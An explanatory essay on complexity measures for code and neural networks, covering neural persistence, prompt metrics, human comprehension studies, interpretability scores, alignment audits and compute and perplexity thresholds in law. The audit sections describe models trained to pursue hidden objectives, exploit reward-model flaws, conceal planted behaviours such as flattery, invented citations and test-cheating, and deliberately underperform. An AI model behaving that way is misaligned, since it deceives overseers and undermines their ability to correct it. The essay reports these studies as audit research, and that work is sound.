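Neural networks also lack the module-by-module repair records that researchers use to test complexity metrics for software. A program fault can usually be traced to a class or function through the commit that fixes it, so researchers can rank modules by a metric and check the ranking against these records. Faulty behaviour in a network may come from thousands of weights that also serve other purposes, and retraining changes nearly all the weights at once.

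### Topological measures

Topology provides measures of structure that don't rely on named parts. Cyclomatic complexity is already topological, because it counts the independent loops in a control-flow graph once an extra edge joins the exit to the entry. Path homology extends the idea to directed graphs and also counts higher-dimensional holes, such as the void inside a hollow sphere.

Huntsman proposed path homology as a complexity measure for programs. On 20,000 randomly generated program outlines built from "if", "while" and "repeat" blocks, it gave the same numbers as cyclomatic complexity. On 20,000 outlines made of random jumps, 55 had a two-dimensional hole as well, which cyclomatic complexity cannot detect. The two measures also differed on compiled code from grep, a text-search program. Huntsman did not test whether path homology predicts faults.

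For networks, the answer is a formula. Samir Chowdhury and colleagues proved in 2019 that a fully connected network with layers of n₁, n₂, … nodes has

(n₁ − 1) × (n₂ − 1) × …

holes of the highest possible dimension and none of any other. An ACAS Xu network has layers of 5, then six times 50, then 5 nodes, which gives 4 × 49^6 × 4, or about 221 billion. The number depends only on the widths of the layers, so it has the same defect as the parameter count.

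Neural persistence uses a network's weights. In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) divide the absolute value of every weight by the largest absolute value in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. They start with a layer's neurons unconnected and add the connections one at a time, strongest first. Whenever a connection of strength w links two separate groups of neurons, they add (1 − w)² to a running total. A layer's neural persistence is the square root of this total, apart from a constant that some versions add and a correction for the layer's size. The network's score is the average over its layers.

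Suppose a layer has two inputs, three outputs and weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05. If the four largest weights all lead to the first two outputs, the first three of them connect those outputs to both inputs, and the fourth adds no new connection between groups. The third output joins the rest only at the weight of 0.1. The total is 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.86, and the score is 0.93. If the four largest weights instead connect all the inputs and outputs, the total is 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14, and the score is 0.37. The measure therefore depends on both the size and the position of the large weights.

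Rieck and colleagues found that neural persistence reflected the effects of two common training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation. They also used it to decide when to stop training, which required no set-aside data and gave accuracy comparable to that of the usual method.

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, then asked whether something simpler could explain these results, as El Emam's group had asked about size. They shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys patterns in their positions but keeps their values. Shuffling changed neural persistence a great deal in single-layer classifiers, but in deeper networks it made a difference mainly in the first layer. In later layers, the change was mostly below 0.02, which is no more than the variation between training runs that differ only in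 their random start.

Without a meaningful pattern in the weights' positions, only their spread is left to measure. Neural persistence in deep networks rose and fell roughly with the logarithm of the weights' variance, which takes one line of code to compute. Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. With variance, training ran two epochs longer on average, and the networks were slightly more accurate on test data.

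Girrbach and colleagues designed a replacement for neural persistence, called deep graph persistence, which follows the strongest paths from inputs to outputs and corrects each layer for its variance. It no longer tracked variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. A version that also uses the network's activations helped detect corrupted images. Nobody in this line of work has compared either measure with verification time or audit effort. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers can change its neural persistence without changing the function it computes.

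### Applications that combine code with prompts

Ordinary programs now include language models, with part of the logic written in English. A developer may use a prompt to tell the model to fix syntax errors if there are any, analyse failures when tests fail, and never change the database without approval. Code metrics don't measure these instructions. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed HECATE, a tool that measures the prompts, the code and the connections between them without running the application.

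HECATE treats a prompt as a list of rules. Its equivalent of cyclomatic complexity per line is the fraction of rules that apply only under a condition. In one component of MetaGPT, a framework for teams of AI agents, 7 of 26 rules are conditional, for a score of 0.27. Xu's team tried 52 candidate metrics, 11 of them traditional, on the 118 components. After controlling for size, they kept only the metrics still associated with three signs of maintenance effort: repeated bug fixes, the number of months with changes, and the number of contributors. Ten metrics passed, including RFC and two Halstead measures. The table gives average correlations for five of the new ones.

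| Metric | Correlation | Correlation with size controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that store memory or state | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Places where the code calls a language model | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Attributes used while running | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Fraction of prompt instructions that are conditional | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Number of prompt templates | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The two prompt metrics remained significant when the analysis also controlled for the number of attributes, so they are not just another measure of the code. Most of the 42 rejected candidates failed for reasons other than size. Some hardly varied between real prompts, and others measured good practice. For instance, prompts that specified the format and role in more detail were associated with less maintenance.

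These correlations are modest, and size is not the only possible confounder. Older or more widely used components tend to collect more fixes, active months and contributors, and the analysis does not control for age or popularity. The check on new projects is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Across 20 components from six repositories, the counts of attributes and of memory attributes kept partial correlations of 0.44 and 0.40, both below the roughly 0.46 needed to be individually significant in a sample that small. The count of calls to a language model, the second-best metric in the main study, did not hold up because newer frameworks hide those calls behind other functions.

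HECATE measures the program around the model. It counts a call to a language model as one call whether the network has a billion parameters or a trillion, just as cyclomatic complexity gives a network a score of 1 when a ReLU is a primitive operation. Its strongest metric also depends on how programmers name attributes, because it identifies memory attributes by searching for terms such as "memory", "state" and "history" in their names, and a network's weights have no names to search.

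## Experiments with people reading networks and reading code

Fault records and commit histories are only indirect evidence of how hard code is to understand, because they show how much trouble it has caused. Some researchers have measured understanding directly by giving people code, a small model or part of a network and testing them on it.

### Reading code

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested 121 metrics on 50 Java methods, five from each of ten software systems. Each of the 63 participants, 38 of whom were bachelor's students, received up to eight methods. They could search the web and browse the code that a method called. When they thought they understood the method, they clicked a button that hid it, then answered three questions about it, such as what a name meant or why the method made a certain call.

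None of the metrics predicted understanding well. After they removed near-duplicates, Scalabrino and colleagues found that 51 of the 73 remaining metrics had no correlation above 0.1 with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were about 0.16, and only one metric had even a weak correlation with reading time. Prediction was difficult partly because readers differ. Scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Models that combined several metrics did better, but not well enough for practical use.

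A newer metric, cognitive complexity, has a better record. SonarSource, a maker of code-analysis tools, introduced it in 2017 to measure how understandable code is. The metric adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow of a program and extra points for nesting. Three "if" statements in a row score 3, while three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

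*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled data from ten studies, including the 50 Java methods, for a total of 427 code snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. If Cognitive Complexity works as a measure of understandability, it should correlate positively with time and negatively with the other three outcomes.

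| Outcome | Studies | Snippets | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 |

The correlation with time ranged from −0.03 to 0.94 across studies. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers may spend longer on difficult code to make sure their answers are right, which would explain why correctness is so little affected.

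The 0.54 is not comparable with the 0.16 from the Java experiment. Scalabrino and colleagues correlated each metric with individual evaluations, whereas Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the results for each snippet, which removes much of the variation between readers. If the difficulty of the code accounted for a tenth of the variation in reading times, a metric that captured that difficulty perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.32 with individual times, but 0.71 with averages over nine readers. The two teams also used different correlation coefficients. On the scale of the pooled analysis, 0.16 would be about 0.25.

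The pooled analysis also did not control for the length of the snippets, so the size confound could account for some of the 0.54.

Brain imaging also suggests that the size of code affects the mental effort of reading it. Peitek and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, scanned 19 people as they read short code snippets and compared the results with more than 41 metrics. The metrics explained the readers' brain activity, behaviour and ratings only to a limited degree. Text length drove attention, and vocabulary size loaded working memory. A later neuroscience study, *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, reports that cyclomatic complexity and SonarSource's metric deviate considerably from programmers' sense of how complex code is.

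### Working through a model by hand

People can read a small enough model much as they read code, by carrying out its calculations. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online to do this and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) and a neural network. For each model, they first calculated the yes-or-no output for one input, then said what it would be for a slightly different input. During the second task they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for a new calculation.

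| Model | Correct on first input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The networks were tiny. Slack and colleagues' printed example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three ReLUs and 25 parameters, although a footnote mentions only one hidden layer. Some people still took over half an hour to work through a network, and their answers for the changed input were not significantly better than guessing. Most of them had evidently followed every step of a calculation without learning how the network would respond to a small change.

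Slack and colleagues then tested whether the number of operations predicts difficulty. They counted every arithmetic and logical operation the computer performs for a given input. Each step down a decision tree takes three operations, and the final answer takes two more, so a five-step path takes 17 operations and a ten-step path takes 32.

People took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The operation counts for logistic regressions and neural networks did not overlap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model. People consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with anything above about 100 operations.

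Factors other than operations also slow readers down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied rule sets, which are lists of "if these conditions hold, recommend that" rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other inclusion criteria.

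| Added complexity | Range tested | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | about 20 seconds over the range |
| Length | 2 to 10 lines, 2 to 5 terms per output | about 10 seconds over the range |
| Repeated conditions | 2 to 5 appearances | a few seconds at most, not significant |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, food and medicine, while length did in only one. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed.

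People also took longer, by 8 seconds in one setting and 13 in the other, when a concept had its own name and definition than when the same conditions were written out inside each rule. Programmers generally expect named concepts to make reading faster. The result may matter for circuits built from dictionary features, since every feature is a new concept the reader has to learn. A circuit with fewer parts could take longer to read if those parts are less familiar. However, Lage and colleagues tested only short rule sets, in which each concept appeared a few times.

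### Operation counts in large networks

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, the number of operations predicted how long participants took because their task was to carry out those operations. The count stops being useful when a network has too many operations for a person to carry out. A language model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 14 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. At one operation per second, a person would need over 440 years to calculate a single token.

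Anyone who interprets such a model has to skip nearly all of the arithmetic. The time they need depends on how well a short explanation can replace the skipped operations, and the operation count doesn't measure that. Like the parameter count, it also stays the same during training if the network always does the full calculation.

### Predicting what excites a unit

For a large network, it is more realistic to test people on one part at a time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this with 767 units from nine image classifiers. A unit here is usually a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image.

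Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that strongly suppressed it. They then had to pick which of two new photographs excited the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. In one version of the task the 18 example images were photographs, and in the other they were synthetic images optimised to excite or suppress the unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

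The smallest model, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The set included convolutional networks and transformers, and one network was trained to resist adversarial images. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Using a larger model, more training data, a newer architecture or a different training scheme did not make the units easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

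Synthetic examples helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. Adversarial training made the synthetic images more useful, but photographs still worked far better. The experiment could have missed small differences between models, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a gap of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice.

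The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that excited or suppressed the unit most in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and was close to chance when they were synthetic images. People could therefore recognise what excited a unit most, but they poorly understood how it responded to less extreme images.

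The result also concerns single units, so large models may still take more effort to interpret than small ones. If two models have equally understandable units and one has ten times as many, describing all the units in the larger model takes ten times the work.

### What the designs can compare

The experiments differ too much for their results to form one scale.

| Material | People | Task | Outcome | Range of complexity |
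|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java methods | 63 | read code, answer three questions | time, correctness, stated understanding | cognitive complexity 0 to 46 |
| Ten pooled code studies | 931 | mostly work out the output or answer questions | time, correctness, ratings, brain activity | medians of 1 to 7.5 |
| Code read in a scanner | 19 | understand short snippets | brain activity, behaviour, ratings | short snippets at several levels |
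| Three kinds of small model | 930 | calculate an output, then predict a change | time, correctness | 2 to 5 inputs |
| Rule sets | 367 | apply rules or check a recommendation | time, correctness, ratings | 2 to 10 lines |
| Units of image classifiers | over 1,900 | pick the image that excites a unit | correctness | 6.8 to 89 million parameters |

Whether a complexity measure appears to work can depend on the outcome being measured. Cognitive complexity predicts the time people take well but predicts their correctness badly, and the additions to the rule sets affected time but not accuracy. The main results for image classifiers use only correctness, so two models could score the same even if people took longer to decide about one model's units.

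The narrow range of complexity also limits the conclusions. The largest image classifier had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, a small difference compared with those between language models. Most of the code snippets were short, and a metric that fails to distinguish between short snippets might still distinguish a short function from a very long one. The participants were mostly students, programmers and online workers who spent minutes on each item, whereas an auditor may spend days on one model, with better tools and more training.

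### Scores that replace the participants

Testing people is expensive. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, 2023) put the cost of the image experiment at $12,000. They tried replacing the participants with a program that picks whichever new photograph looks more like the images that excite the unit. The program agreed fairly well with people's choices for units in the early layers of one network, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but less well for units in later layers.

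Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved on this with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph, their method subtracts its average similarity to the suppressing examples from its average similarity to the exciting ones. Suppose the photograph that excites the unit has similarities of 0.6 to the exciting examples and 0.4 to the suppressing ones, a difference of 0.2, and the other photograph has 0.45 and 0.5, a difference of −0.05. The gap of 0.25 between these differences favours the right answer, so a formula converts it into a probability above ½. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 such tasks.

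The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's accuracy across models and 0.80 across units. The correlation across units is close to its maximum of about 0.82, which is set by the noise in people's answers. In a stricter test, the team used the score to choose the easiest and hardest units in two networks before anyone had seen them. A new group of 236 people did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

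The team could then score more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet had the highest interpretability score. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. This suggests that interpretability declines, whereas the human experiment had found only that it did not improve. Wider layers tended to score higher, which is consistent with the finding that widening weight-sparse transformers produced smaller circuits, though other differences between the layers could explain the higher scores.

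In one network, the score rose steeply during the first pass through the training data and then fell as accuracy improved. The team suggests that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaced them with more complex ones. But the score was already above chance before training, apparently because many of the untrained units responded to colour. A high score therefore means that people can recognise what activates a unit, even if the unit has learned nothing useful.

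The team hopes researchers will eventually train networks to score well. That would require new checks with people, because training could raise a network's score by making the images that activate a unit most look alike, while the unit's response to other images remained hard to understand.

### Language models

The image experiments do not establish whether scale makes the units of language models easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues' automated score relies on visual similarity, so they leave open whether it can be extended to language models. Researchers have automated a related test for text, in which one language model describes a neuron in another. Jing Huang and colleagues have questioned whether an early version of this method produced correct descriptions.

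Tigges and colleagues obtained 95% accuracy with neuron descriptions in a test of this kind, but a model did the judging. The figure is also for a single network, so it can't be used to judge the effect of size. Telling a neuron's passages from random text is also easy, and in the image experiment people's accuracy dropped when the comparison became slightly harder.

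## Audits of deployed models and thresholds in law

Researchers have also tested human auditors on whole language models by planting a behaviour in a model and asking the auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting known flaws in its reward model (the system that scores a model's answers during training). Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had planted it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and examined its activations with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

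All four teams audited the same network, so its complexity cannot explain why one failed. The most likely explanation is a difference in access, although four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill. In another exercise that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that querying the models was also not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Repeating the exercise with an AI auditor

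Human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each in four copies of the same language model. They trained two of the copies on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained all 56 models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

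The agent could generate up to 25,000 tokens in each audit and then had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess matched it. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool set. The table shows the share of audits that succeeded for some of the tool sets.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
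| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

A second model wrote up to 100 prompts at a time for the batch tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often did not use them. The last two tools in the table made the agent's results worse because it followed false leads from them. For instance, steering a model towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the model did not have.

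Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. It succeeded in only 22.2% when the model had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Success varied by behaviour too. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

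These 56 models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so they have the same architecture and parameter count. Any measure that depends only on architecture would give them all the same score.

Tools that look inside the network were less useful than the batch tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. In one case, sparse autoencoder features about AI governance helped the agent discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 audits with the sparse autoencoder tool, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the batch tools. If auditors can find a fault fastest from a model's outputs, the size of the circuit behind the fault may have little effect on how long they take.

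Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent often had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. An auditor in this position has to search a large space of possible faults, and none of the usual complexity measures describes the size of that space.

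The planted behaviours came from narrow additional training, which tends to leave clear traces in a network's activations. Faults that arise during a model's main training may be more diffuse and harder to find.

### Testing complexity as a predictor of audit effort

None of these auditing studies tested whether a complexity measure predicts how much effort an audit takes. The closest evidence is the local-volume test of a poisoned image classifier, which involved no auditor.

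The 56 AuditBench models would be a good first test of whether more complex models are harder to audit. Someone could estimate the LLC of each model, or the number of neurons it needs per token, and check whether the models with higher scores were harder to audit. All the models have the same parameter count, so size could not produce a spurious correlation. The comparison would have to be between models with the same planted behaviour, because some behaviours are much harder to audit than others. The additional training changed each network only slightly, so the differences in complexity might be smaller than the errors in estimating them.

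A fuller study would also vary the size of the network. The Gemma 3 family, for example, comes in five sizes. Planting 14 behaviours in each size by two methods would give 140 models, and 16 audits of each would make 2,240 audits. The researchers would need to do four things to make the results informative:

- calculate the complexity measures before the audits begin;
- check that each behaviour appears about equally often at every size, because a small model might simply display it less;
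- let the auditor work until it names the behaviour or reaches a generous limit, and record the effort it took;
- include models with no planted behaviour, to count false alarms.

A measure would pass if it predicted effort better than the parameter count did, both here and in a second family of models that the researchers had not used to choose the measure. Sheshadri and colleagues have planted their 14 behaviours in a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, and released the results for others to use. But comparing it with Llama 3.3 70B would not isolate the effect of size, because different companies trained the two models on different data.

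### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside auditors have recently gained much more access to commercial models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

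OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements address the obstacle that probably caused the fourth team to fail in 2025. They could also provide the first field data on audit effort if the evaluators recorded the time they spent on each model and the methods they used. But these records could not show how many faults the evaluators missed.

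Anthropic has published one comparison of audit results by model size. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports scores from automated audits of four Claude models, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The score fell as the models became larger and more capable, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, also gives these figures.

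Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be being tested, which could have improved its score. In any case, the scores measure the faults that the audits found, not how hard those faults were to find. A larger model could have fewer faults and still need a longer audit.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, to decide which models require scrutiny. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

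The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for doing so:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability;
- the model's reach among businesses;
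- the number of registered users.

The parameter count is therefore one of seven considerations, and it has no cut-off. The Act does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, according to 机器之心.

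A standard estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting each token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below both the European and Californian thresholds. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, is 3.8 × 10^25, above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

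Training compute measures neither the size of a network nor its complexity. A model with 700 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens would use the same training compute as Llama 3.3 70B, which has a tenth as many parameters. The 56 AuditBench models differed greatly in how hard they were to audit, even though they all had nearly the same training compute, because their additional training used very little.

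Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability. The preamble to the EU AI Act calls it one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do, and adds that developers plan their computing in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Compute is also measured in the same unit for every architecture, and a high threshold spares small developers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that these advantages make compute a suitable first filter, to be followed by tests of the model itself, but that it should not determine which safeguards a model needs.

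Sara Hooker was more critical the same year, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. One reason was that smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* makes the related point that training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute. Its main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

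Later evidence supports these criticisms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing.

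backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, and worries about what it means for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have exceeded the threshold.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this could affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A lower threshold would cover more of today's models, but it would have the same weakness as the old one if algorithms keep improving. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Like NASA's limit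 on cyclomatic complexity, a crude compute threshold can still usefully trigger a review, but only if the models that need review cross it.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that takes better algorithms into account. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4. The usual loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The proposal concerns loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

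Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's leaders, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could rise as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

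The case for perplexity is that one number summarises a wide range of abilities. Unlike benchmark scores, it doesn't reach a maximum. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. Kaplan agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Its first drawback is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The table shows several models' pretraining losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's.

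| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. METR likewise found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the capability index had not accelerated comparably.

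Perplexity is also easy to game. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could make its model's perplexity worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the training objective. To lower a capability score, it would have to weaken its product or misreport the results. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be extremely capable.

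Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. The audit scores for the four Claude models offer some support for this worry, since the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's opposite concern, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

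Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave possible. In 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The ratio might not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

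Perplexities are also difficult to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on the data used for training and testing. Ivanov's results suggest that this problem is manageable, at least when one person tests all the models, because perplexities on three different mixtures of text correlated strongly after a correction for tokens.

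Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores measured after all training is complete, tests of whether monitoring still works, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also argues that these tests and estimates deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

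Perplexity and the capability index measure what a model can do rather than how complex it is. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, but in a two-part code the loss covers only the data, not the length of the model. Two models can therefore have the same loss and differ greatly in complexity, as Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense transformers did in circuit size.

The distinction matters for OpenAI's proposal because, as Kaplan summarises it, companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. They could use perplexity to determine when they had reached the limit, but they would need another measure for the milestone. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow, which would make the milestone harder to reach at each successive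 limit.
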